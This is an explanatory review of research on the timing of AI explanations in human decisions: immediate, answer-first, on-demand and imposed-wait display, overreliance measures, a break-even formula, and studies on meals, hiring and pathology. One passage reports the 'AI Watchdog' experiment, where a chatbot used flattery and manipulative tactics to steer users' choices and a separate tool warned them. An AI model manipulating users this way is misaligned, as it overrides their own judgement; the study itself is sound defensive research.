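# When to show an AI's rationale: immediate, delayed and on-demand explanations in human-AI decisions

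## What is being timed, and how its effects are measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer to a case and a person decides whether to accept it. Doctors use such systems in diagnosis, employers in hiring and judges in bail hearings. Many of the systems also display reasons, such as a shaded patch on an image, the factors that counted most or a paragraph of text. So far, showing reasons has mostly not helped people catch the system's mistakes, as designers had hoped it would. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 meta-study in which explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. One response is to keep the same reasons but change when they appear.

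The recommendation is the answer the AI proposes, without its reasons. It becomes advice once the person sees it. The rationale, or explanation, consists of the reasons given for the recommendation.

### One X-ray, four timings

A clinician must decide from an X-ray whether a bone in the wrist is broken. An AI system has processed the same image. Its recommendation is "fracture", and its rationale is a shaded area near the end of the bone, with a sentence about a gap in the bone's outline.

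With immediate display, the image, the recommendation and the rationale appear together, and the clinician gives one answer. Her independent judgement, meaning the answer she would have formed before the AI influenced her, is not recorded, and she may never form one.

In answer-first display, a person sees the image alone and records her own answer, such as "no fracture". The AI's answer and reasons then appear, and she may keep her answer or change it.

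On-demand display puts a button for showing the rationale beside the image. If she feels sure, she never presses it. Pressing it takes extra time and effort but doesn't change the work of checking the rationale, because she still has to read the sentence and compare the shaded area with the bone.

With an imposed wait, the person reading the image sees only the image for perhaps thirty seconds before the advice and reasons appear. The design doesn't require her to reach a view first, so she may spend the wait studying the bone or looking at her phone.

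The last three are common forms of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision to make the person think about the case. She may still skim the rationale without testing it (passive reading), or she may open it, spend time on it and look back at the image (inspection, which an experimenter can observe). Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and complain that researchers introduce methods to raise engagement but barely measure how people engage with them.

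### Recommendation, rationale or the whole assistant

In the wrist example, the recommendation and the rationale were timed together, but they can be timed separately. The word "fracture" could appear at once and the shading only after a click, or the shading could appear first and the word later. An experimenter can also withhold the entire assistant. These are different treatments, and a result for one does not carry over to the others without further argument.

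Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a theoretical reason to distinguish delaying a recommendation from delaying its rationale. In their model, a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the facts of the case and the AI's recommendation gains nothing from an explanation, because it only repeats, less precisely, what she already has. Delaying the recommendation therefore withholds information, while delaying the rationale withholds help in using information, which is valuable only because real clinicians are not perfectly rational.

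Some experiments separate the recommendation from the explanation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) has one condition built around a recommendation, another with the AI's explanation but no recommendation, and a third in which people weigh evidence for the possible hypotheses. Comparing the first two gives some evidence of what a recommendation adds. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, instead varied whether the AI gave a recommendation. It stayed silent on a random subset of personal finance decisions, and participants knew about this policy. The results concern how often to advise: people who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of the advice they received, while those who rated it low tended to accept less.

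Delaying access to the whole assistant is an even bigger change. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 participants, one group attempted the task before using a generative AI system, a second had the system throughout and a third had none. The first group did best and wrote more prompts than the second. But people can also use a chatbot to get facts, request a draft or argue with its replies, so the result can't isolate the effect of delaying a rationale.

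### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments in this field use a structure from research on how people take advice from each other. The usual reference for this structure is Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). One person, the judge, makes an initial judgement, receives advice and then makes a final judgement. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* explains that comparing the two judgements shows how far the judge moved towards the advice.

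In a recent version from *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants read a profile, for instance of a worker in 1994, and predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. They rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. The AI's prediction and a short explanation in ordinary language then appear at the same time. Participants have to pick out the features highlighted in the explanation so that they cannot skip it, which forces more attention than an ordinary screen would. They then make a second prediction and rate their confidence again. The AI was right on 35 of 50 cases.

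When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance the judge moved divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), the judge says 150, the adviser says 163, and the judge revises to 155, so the weight is 5/13, or about 0.38. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. Averages commonly fall between 0.2 and 0.3, so people tend to give their own first estimate well over half the weight.

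Yes-or-no answers need a different treatment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ into four outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

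The table leaves out cases where the clinician and the AI agree, because if both say "fracture", her final "fracture" doesn't show whose judgement she followed. Guo and colleagues also exclude agreement by defining a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from her own.

Experiments that collect a single answer cannot measure how often people give way when they disagree with the AI. Suppose that 90 of a clinician's 100 final answers match the AI's, and that she never abandons an answer the AI shares. If she would have agreed with it on 85 cases anyway, she gave way in 5 of 15 disagreements, or a third. If she would have agreed on only 60, she gave way in 30 of 40, or three quarters. The experiment would record the same 90 matches in both cases. This is why the three-step design is popular. Raees and Papangelis found it in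 20 of their 22 studies and a single-step procedure in four, some of which used both.

An AI's advice can do harm even when it agrees with the person's own judgment. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a physician who treats the AI's view as independent of her own when both rest partly on the same test results, so she counts the shared evidence twice. With a yes-or-no answer, this error may appear only as unwarranted confidence, which is a reason to record confidence before and after the advice, as Tsuchiya and Baba did.

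### The first answer is itself an intervention

Asking people for a first answer may change their later one. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who formed an estimate before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. Those who received the advice first moved away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up near it. They were also more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to look for further cues. According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this work, people who decided first were more accurate and less swayed by bad advice, though both orders were better than no advice.

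So the judge-advisor design affects the decisions it is used to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may cling to their initial guess, and that many real decisions never include a human judgement made before the AI is involved. They confine their analysis to the single-step case. Two methods partly avoid the problem. Researchers can have participants work through all the cases alone before any advice appears, as Guo and colleagues describe, although this too makes people commit to an answer. They can also estimate the missing first answers statistically. Schoeffer and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Tejeda and colleagues that did so with a cognitive model.

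Answer-first display differs from immediate display both in when the advice appears and in whether the person must commit to an answer before seeing it. An imposed wait of similar length changes only when the advice appears, so an experiment with all three conditions could separate the effects of delay and commitment.

### Overreliance, underreliance and a break-even point

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Studies usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept, and underreliance as the share of right advice that they reject. This measure of overreliance includes cases that a person would have got wrong without the AI. The table above is stricter, since it counts only switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

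Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance differently, as accepting a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right. This measure ignores which recommendations a person accepts. In their example, an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and the person accepts 7 recommendations, so the two shares match. Her accuracy could still be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 she accepts. Counting case by case avoids this problem because it records whether each recommendation she accepted or rejected was correct.

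*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) says that delaying recommendations may reduce overreliance but may also increase underreliance. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. The numbers below illustrate this and don't come from an experiment.

An AI gives advice on 100 two-option cases and is correct on 80. Delay cuts acceptance of incorrect advice by 20 percentage points and raises rejection of correct advice by 7 points.

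| | Immediate display | Delayed display | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (20 cases) | 60% | 40% | +4.0 |
| Right advice rejected (80 cases) | 10% | 17% | −5.6 |
| Correct final decisions | 80.0 | 78.4 | −1.6 |

Delay lowers accuracy even though it reduces overreliance by nearly three times as much as it increases underreliance, because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. The net change in accuracy depends on how much the two rates change, not on their starting values of 60% and 10%.

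The general rule follows directly. Let p be the AI's accuracy. Delay gains (1 − p) × (fall in overreliance) and loses p × (rise in underreliance). Setting the two equal gives

break-even accuracy = (fall in overreliance) / (fall in overreliance + rise in underreliance).

Here the gains and losses are equal when the AI is right 20/27 of the time, or about 74%. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the same delay would gain 6 cases per hundred and lose 4.9. At 90%, it would gain 2 and lose 6.3.

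The clinician in the example has become better at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between her acceptance rates for the two grew from 30 points (90% against 60%) to 43 (83% against 40%). But she has also become more reluctant to accept advice, right or wrong, and with an AI this accurate, that reluctance lowers her accuracy more than her better discernment raises it. Guo and colleagues draw a related formal distinction between the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell which cases favour it. Accuracy alone cannot show which of these a change of timing affected.

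The formula assumes that the two rates stay fixed as the AI's accuracy varies, but people may well adjust to a system they find more or less reliable. It also treats both errors as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice is twice as bad as rejecting right advice, the break-even point rises to 40/47, or 85%, and the delay becomes worthwhile.

Finally, it needs two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one. With more options, a person can reject bad advice and still choose badly. She can also follow the advice in part, which a simple count of acceptances and rejections would not show. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that when advice was poor, people who chose a plan adjacent to the AI's reached the best treatment far more often than those who chose an unrelated one.

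### Five rival mechanisms

If changing the timing of an explanation alters people's decisions, at least five mechanisms could be responsible, and they lead to different expectations about which timing will help.

Anchoring is the tendency for an answer seen early to draw later judgements towards it. A clinician who has read "fracture", for example, looks for a break. If this is the main problem, the advice should come after she has formed a view. It is less clear that extra time helps once she has seen the advice. In four studies with 898 participants, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier could not confirm that less time to adjust leaves estimates closer to the anchor. The findings of Rader and colleagues are a further complication, because their participants moved away from advice they saw first.

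A second possibility is that people accept the AI's answer because checking its rationale takes more effort. Dual-process theories describe this as quick, intuitive thinking overriding slow, deliberate thinking, while cost-benefit models describe it as a choice about whether checking is worth the effort. On the cost-benefit view, a delay does little unless it makes checking easier or more worthwhile, and an extra click could mean that fewer people read the rationale at all.

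A clinician who has recorded "no fracture" may also become attached to that answer and defend it against both good and bad advice. This would reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, as in the worked example, without any closer reading of the rationale. The low average weight people give to advice fits this explanation, but it also fits the explanation that people know their own reasons better than the adviser's. A good rationale should help in that case, but it may not help people who are attached to their first answer.

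Readers may also take a rationale as a sign that the system is competent, regardless of its content. A fluent paragraph gives that impression even when read passively. If so, showing the rationale immediately would make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and an empty rationale would do this nearly as well as an informative one.

The last mechanism, self-selection, applies to on-demand display. People who ask for help differ from people who do not. They may be less sure, face a harder case or have a higher need for cognition, a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Seeking advice* extends the judge-advisor design to on-demand help by letting people sample as many opinions as they like before they revise. If those who open a rationale then decide better, the rationale may not be the cause. A sound comparison sets everyone assigned to the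 on-demand button, including those who never pressed it, against everyone assigned to another display.

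## The nutrition experiment: four ways to time an explanation

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared showing an AI's explanation immediately, on request, after participants had given their own answer, and after an imposed wait. Its 199 participants tried to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Much of the later work on cognitive forcing builds on this experiment. It gives good evidence that interrupting people can reduce overreliance, but much weaker evidence about which timing to choose or whether the explanations contributed to the result.

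### Why interrupt people at all

Dual-process theory calls quick, intuitive thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. People use System 1 for most of the day because it usually works. Experts rely on it too, since recognising familiar patterns is a large part of expertise.

Designers of explainable AI had tended to assume that users would engage System 2, reading each explanation and rejecting the advice when they spotted a faulty one. Buçinca and colleagues thought this unlikely, because checking every explanation is tiring. They proposed that people form a general impression of the AI's competence and use it to decide whether to follow the AI. If so, an explanation can increase overreliance just by being on the screen. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that researchers at the Wharton School have since proposed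 adding "artificial cognition" to dual-process theory as a third system.

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where it includes checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements to explicitly rule out an alternative. Results there are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' decisions in practice cases, but also a study by Sherbino in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce students' errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that interrupting people as they decide works better than teaching them about bias in advance.

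Two studies from 2019 had already tested interruptions in decisions people made with algorithms. Park and colleagues slowed an algorithm to delay its recommendation, and Buçinca and colleagues cite the result as evidence that delay alone can improve outcomes. Green and Chen had people make their own prediction before seeing a risk score, and they made better decisions than people who saw the score first. As Buçinca and colleagues describe them, both studies changed when a recommendation appeared, so we can't learn from them when to show the reasons for it.

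### The meal task

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten. They then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list of about ten. Someone guessing would get the first choice right 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

The simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrate. The explanation gave figures for how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste. Flavour similarity was the number of flavour molecules two ingredients share, divided by the number found in either. The AI ranked the replacements by the harmonic mean of the two figures, which favours options that do reasonably well on both.

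Buçinca and colleagues designed the AI's errors as failures to recognise ingredients. Suppose a plate holds rice, chicken and carrots. When the AI is wrong, it misses the rice and suggests replacing the carrots instead. The carbohydrate and flavour figures may be accurate for carrots, so studying them won't reveal the mistake. But anyone who compares the list of recognised ingredients with the photograph can see that the list omits the rice. This check is easy, probably much easier than testing the reasons behind a diagnosis or a loan decision.

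One group worked without an AI. The others used one of these five designs:

| Design | What participants saw | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, explanation | Suggestion and explanation with the meal | A common approach, used as a baseline |
| Immediate, uncertainty | The same, plus a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure | Another common approach, also a baseline |
| On-demand | Suggestion and explanation only after pressing a button | People may engage with advice they asked for, and resist it less |
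| Answer-first | Suggestion and explanation after an initial answer, which they could revise | Disagreement may make people curious about the AI's reasons |
| Imposed wait | Suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds of "AI is processing the image" | People may form a hypothesis while waiting, then test the explanation against it |

In all five, the recommendation and the rationale arrived together.

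The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve. The researchers excluded 49 participants because, on more than 55% of questions, they chose to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate.

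Buçinca and colleagues predicted that forcing would improve decisions when the AI was wrong, and therefore improve decisions overall. They also expected that, when the AI was wrong, people would make the best decisions with the designs they liked least.

### Better against wrong advice, no better overall

For the main analysis, the researchers pooled the two immediate designs and compared them with the three forcing designs, also pooled.

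| | No AI | Immediate display | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate source found, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Carbohydrate source found, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient chosen | – | 27% | 26% |
| Whole swap right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

People working alone found the carbohydrate source in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong. People who immediately saw the AI's advice found the source in only 8% of them. Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost. It reduced copying of the AI's mistake from 64% to 48% and left other mistakes almost unchanged, so most of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have followed the AI.

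The result for the whole swap was weaker. Forcing raised correct answers from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, but the fall in copying, from 30% to 26%, was not statistically significant.

Across all questions, forcing and immediate display did not differ significantly on any measure of performance, so the prediction that forcing would improve decisions overall was not supported. Both led to better performance than no AI, but worse than the 75% accuracy participants would have reached by accepting every AI suggestion.

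If forcing also made people reject some good advice, that would explain the lack of an overall difference. The published tables don't give accuracy for the questions the AI got right, but it can be estimated from the other figures. With immediate display, people got 56% right across all twelve questions and 8% right on the three with wrong advice, which implies about 72% on the other nine. The same calculation gives about 67% for forcing and 40% for no AI. These are rough estimates from rounded, adjusted averages, and rounding alone could put the 5-point difference between the displays anywhere from 3 to 7. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), also say forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions. They treat forcing as a change in how much effort thinking takes, a view they tested with mazes.

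So forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. The break-even formula applies here if we use changes in correct answers instead of changes in reliance. It then no longer requires exactly two options. The break-even AI accuracy is 19/24, or about 79%, close to the simulated AI's 75%. If both changes stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lead to 2.6 fewer correct answers per hundred.

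### Did people read the explanations?

Forcing might reduce overreliance simply by making people ignore the AI more often. With on-demand display, for example, someone who never presses the button is working without an AI.

As a rough test, suppose that 46% of the answers under forcing came from people who ignored the AI and did as well as the group without one, and the rest came from people who behaved as they would with immediate display. Together, they would find the carbohydrate source 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, which matches the experiment. But their accuracy on the other questions would be only about 57%, compared with the 67% implied by the experiment's figures. People in the forcing designs therefore seem to have told good advice from bad better than they would have by ignoring the AI at random.

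They could have done that without reading the explanation. A participant who has already noticed the rice needs only the AI's suggestion, "replace the carrots", to see that something is wrong. Someone with a button can skip the AI on easy meals and ask for help on hard ones. In both cases, the person relies on their independent judgement. The reported measures can't distinguish this from closer reading because they include only answers and questionnaire ratings, not how often people pressed the button, how long they spent on the explanation or whether they looked back at the photograph.

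No design showed the recommendation immediately and delayed only its explanation, or delayed a recommendation that had no explanation. Either comparison would have helped show what the explanation contributed. The experiment therefore tested the timing of the recommendation and explanation together.

### Why the experiment can't rank the timings

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well, because each had few participants. The comparison of immediate display with forcing uses 663 decisions with wrong advice, at three per block. That makes 221 blocks across five designs, or about 44 per design if the split was even. With samples this small, a noticeable difference between two timings could easily fail to reach significance.

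This is a pity, because the experiment had the conditions needed to separate the effect of delay from that of commitment. If the protection came from committing to an answer, answer-first display should have done better than the 30-second wait. If the two had done equally well in a much larger sample, time to look at the meal would be the more likely cause. Even then, the comparison would need care, because people chose how long to spend on a first answer but could not choose the length of the wait.

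The designs also differ in how much time and effort they take. A button takes one click when someone wants help, while the wait adds 30 seconds to every case. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) starts from settings such as emergency rooms, where doctors need assistance that makes them faster as well as more accurate. A compulsory wait is hard to justify in such settings.

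### What participants thought of the designs

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust (3.72 with forcing, 3.91 with immediate display) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78) did not differ significantly. Participants found the task about equally hard with forcing (2.84) and immediate display (2.86), and hardest with no AI.

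Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is a tradeoff between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their main evidence is that participants who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. But these correlations could appear even if every participant used the same design, because people who trust an AI more tend to follow it more often, including when it is wrong. The higher complexity ratings are better evidence of a cost, though a difference of a third of a point on a five-point scale is modest.

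### Later tests, some with language models

The two 2019 studies and the nutrition experiment all predate the wide use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The nutrition experiment also tested only one low-stakes task, with a simulated AI. Researchers have since tried cognitive forcing on other tasks, with mixed results. None of the later experiments described here repeats the meal task, so they test the general idea and are not direct replications.

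In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative tactics to steer their choices. Some of them saw a warning from a separate tool when it detected manipulation. The warning by itself cut compliance with the chatbot's steering from 71.7% to 53.7%. Another group had to write a response to the warning, and their compliance did not differ detectably from that of people who had no warning. This may be because writing the response took attention away from the chatbot's message, but the experiment didn't measure attention. With only 30 people in each condition, it could detect medium-sized effects but not small ones.

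*AI Watchdog* also cites a more direct failure, in which cognitive forcing did not mitigate the bias from biased AI advice about mental health emergencies (Vejandla et al., 2026).

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, with a planted error in the output for each of three tasks. After giving a first opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the group that considered a failed or changed step accepted it most often. These two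 groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

A second analysis in the same paper makes the result harder to interpret. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the unadjusted figures, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, it had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45). The adjusted order of all four groups is the exact reverse of the unadjusted order, and the tasks with and without errors swap places too. One would expect this pattern if the statistical model were predicting inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. In that case looking for assumptions helped, but if the results are correct as printed, it did harm. The study does support the claim that the choice of question matters. Participants weren't good judges of this, since they found the question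 about a failed step more helpful.

These failures are evidence against the broad idea that making people do more work will protect them from bad advice. They are weaker evidence against delaying the advice. In both Ghosh and colleagues' work and *AI Watchdog*, participants saw the AI's output before the step meant to make them think, so they had no time set aside to form their own view first. If the improvement in the nutrition experiment came from people looking at the plate before they saw the advice, a written exercise after the advice would not reproduce it.

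Cognitive forcing can also mean withholding part of an explanation to make people work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) with 264 people finding shortest paths through graphs and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. On these tasks, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

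### Does it depend on who is thinking?

Buçinca and colleagues were worried that forcing would mainly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking. They measured need for cognition with four questions and split participants into two halves at the median. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | High need for cognition: immediate → forcing | Low need for cognition: immediate → forcing |
|---|---|---|
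| Carbohydrate source found | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Another wrong ingredient chosen | 16% → 15% | 38% → 39% |
| Whole swap right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

The researchers conclude that forcing helped the high group more, but the evidence for this is weak. Both groups got significantly better at finding the carbohydrate source, by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). Only the high group changed significantly on the whole swap and on copying the AI's wrong ingredient. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the groups differ. Showing that requires comparing the two changes directly, and the researchers report only separate tests for each group.

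Surprisingly, with immediate display, people who enjoy thinking copied the AI's mistakes more often than people who enjoy it less (77% against 50%), although they did better at the task overall. The low group made more mistakes of their own instead, so low overreliance can mean that someone is choosing badly without the AI's help. The high group also liked being interrupted less than the low group did. The high group's trust fell from 3.89 with immediate display to 3.56 with forcing, while the low group's stayed at 3.93.

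Later evidence on the trait is mixed. De Jong and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found something closer to the opposite when they reanalysed data from 242 people judging loan and job applications. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people low in need for cognition were less likely to copy it if they saw reasons specific to the case than if they saw a summary of the AI's general rules. People high in the trait were more likely to copy it if they saw the case-specific reasons.

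The reversal is based on 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = .041). The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Cau and Spano report copying rates between 11% and 28%, but their model's coefficients imply 81% for one group in the hiring task. They did not compare timings, but they cite an earlier experiment with on-demand explanations in which people high in need for cognition were no less prone to overreliance.

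Other differences between people may matter as much. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 participants judged statements about food and could choose whether to see ChatGPT's decisions and explanations. Their use of ChatGPT varied with how they each made decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues suggested tailoring forcing to the person, perhaps with stricter interruptions for people low in need for cognition, who seemed to mind them less. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* takes up this suggestion and treats need for cognition as a particularly relevant difference between users, citing the earlier finding that people high in it gain more from forcing. A system that adapts in this way needs to know which group a given display helps, and the evidence so far does not establish that.

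## Answering first, then seeing the AI's reasoning

In the nutrition experiment, people who answered first saw the AI's suggestion and explanation together afterwards, so the effect of the explanation alone was unknown. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) measured that effect in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. All 752 participants answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation, but only some saw its reasoning. Participants who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even when they knew something important that the AI didn't.

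### A hiring task with one private fact

Participants played a hiring manager. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined who should be hired. Personality fit carried the most weight (1.5, against 1.2 for experience and 1 for education). Participants didn't know the formula and had to work out the pattern from ten past decisions.

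For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, as the AI did. For the next 20, they also saw a personality-fit score, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this score. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second.

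The AI's list of past decisions shows that it was missing information. Two earlier candidates had identical records, with a 3 for education and a 2 for experience, but the company hired one and rejected the other.

Participants decided whether to hire each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct answer, first or final, up to $6 on top of a $4 fee. Without payment for the first answer, people could have clicked anything and waited for the AI. The decision buttons also stayed locked for five seconds at each stage. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't learn from results how reliable the AI was.

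The researchers randomly assigned about 250 people to each of three groups, which saw no reasoning, one paragraph of it or three paragraphs. In the paper's example, the candidate has a 1 for education and a 3 for experience. The one-paragraph explanation is that the company rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education, so it should not hire this candidate. The three-paragraph explanation adds two more arguments for the same conclusion.

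The rationale appeared word by word, immediately followed by the recommendation. The group without reasoning watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief text took to appear. This kept waiting time equal between those two groups, since a wait might itself suggest that the AI was working hard. The spinner didn't match the extensive group's longer wait. At 20 words a second, the brief example takes about three seconds to appear and the extensive one about nine.

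Chen and colleagues used this animation to make sure people read the reasoning. But 20 words a second is 1,200 a minute, several times faster than most people read. Participants would have had to skim, or go back over the text once the animation stopped.

The text was also tidier than an AI system's raw reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the original, and the researchers prompted a model to condense it into three reasons supporting the decision, written as if the AI were still deciding. The brief version had to end in a clear decision. This editing probably removed much of the doubt and self-correction that Chen and colleagues thought might help people judge the AI. Their results therefore apply to polished summaries like those in commercial chatbots, and may not apply to raw reasoning.

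### Reasoning increased agreement

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers matching the AI, first half | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final answers matching the AI, second half | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Fall in agreement between halves (points) | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Gain in accuracy between halves (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups used the private fact, agreeing with the AI less in the second half and becoming more accurate. But in the two groups that saw reasoning, agreement fell less and accuracy rose less than in the group without reasoning, and all of these differences were statistically significant. The effects are modest, as four extra percentage points of agreement over 20 candidates is less than one candidate per person.

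Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning "crowds out" what people know. The accuracy gains are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each one compares a group's second half with its own first half. A group can gain less because it finished lower or because it started higher. The researchers say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when people were right to rely on the AI, so part of the extensive group's 3.2-point shortfall may reflect a better start.

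The agreement rates put a rough limit on that part. In the first half, the extensive group agreed with the AI on 2.0 more candidates per hundred than the group without reasoning. If reasoning didn't make people reject more of the wrong advice, it raised their accuracy by at most 2.0 points. At least 1.2 points of the shortfall would then be a real loss in the second half. The same calculation gives at least 0.7 points for the brief group. So reasoning probably stopped people from making full use of the private fact, but the loss may have been closer to one point than to three.

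The two extra paragraphs made no detectable difference to agreement. People may have taken any reasoning as a sign of competence, or they may have read only the first paragraph, which made much the same argument in both versions. A group that saw empty or irrelevant text would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern with explanations that also appeared word by word. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, and much of the increase came from cases the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

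### Did answering first rule out anchoring?

Chen and colleagues say their design rules out anchoring because participants made an independent decision before seeing the AI's. It does rule out one form, since the AI's answer on a candidate couldn't affect a participant's first judgment of that candidate. All three groups saw a recommendation, so seeing one can't by itself explain why two of the groups agreed with it more than the third did.

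But advice can also influence people's final answers after they have formed their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced the experts' final figures almost as much as their own earlier ones did. Wrong advice overturned correct earlier judgements at a rate of about 7%.

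Rosbach and colleagues call the AI's influence anchoring. If they are right, answering independently first does not prevent anchoring. Their definition is very broad, though, since sensible use of advice would look the same. As they note, it is often rational to give equal weight to someone else's independent and well-meant estimate. So their result doesn't prove that anchoring occurred in the hiring task, but it shows that the claim to have ruled it out depends on a narrow definition of anchoring.

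Participants also saw the AI's work on every candidate, so after the first candidate, their "first" answers were no longer free of its influence. By the time personality fit appeared, the reasoning groups had seen 20 arguments based entirely on education and experience. They may have learned to judge candidates the same way and given personality fit too little weight in their first answers.

Showing the AI's reasoning could increase agreement by making people give way more often or by changing their first answers. Suppose that, without reasoning, a person's first answers match the AI's on 70 of 100 candidates and she switches to the AI's answer on 7 of the other 30, so 77 final answers match. With reasoning, the total could rise to 81 because she switches on 11 of the 30, or because her first answers match on 74 and she still switches on 7. Chen and colleagues report agreement only for final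 answers, so their figures fit both explanations. In the second case, answering first fails to protect the person's judgement because the AI has already shaped it.

In either case, the reasoning influenced people even though they always answered first. This is good evidence that committing to an answer doesn't make someone immune to persuasion. Answering first may still have weakened the reasoning's influence, but we can't tell from this experiment because everyone in it answered first. Among people who hadn't, the reasoning might have raised agreement by the same four points, or by ten, in which case answering first would have prevented most of the effect.

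To find out, researchers would need two more groups who see the AI's output straight away, one with reasoning and one without. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, varied when reasoning appeared and found no significant effect, but they had only 68 participants and didn't ask any of them to answer first.

### Many people barely looked at the explanations

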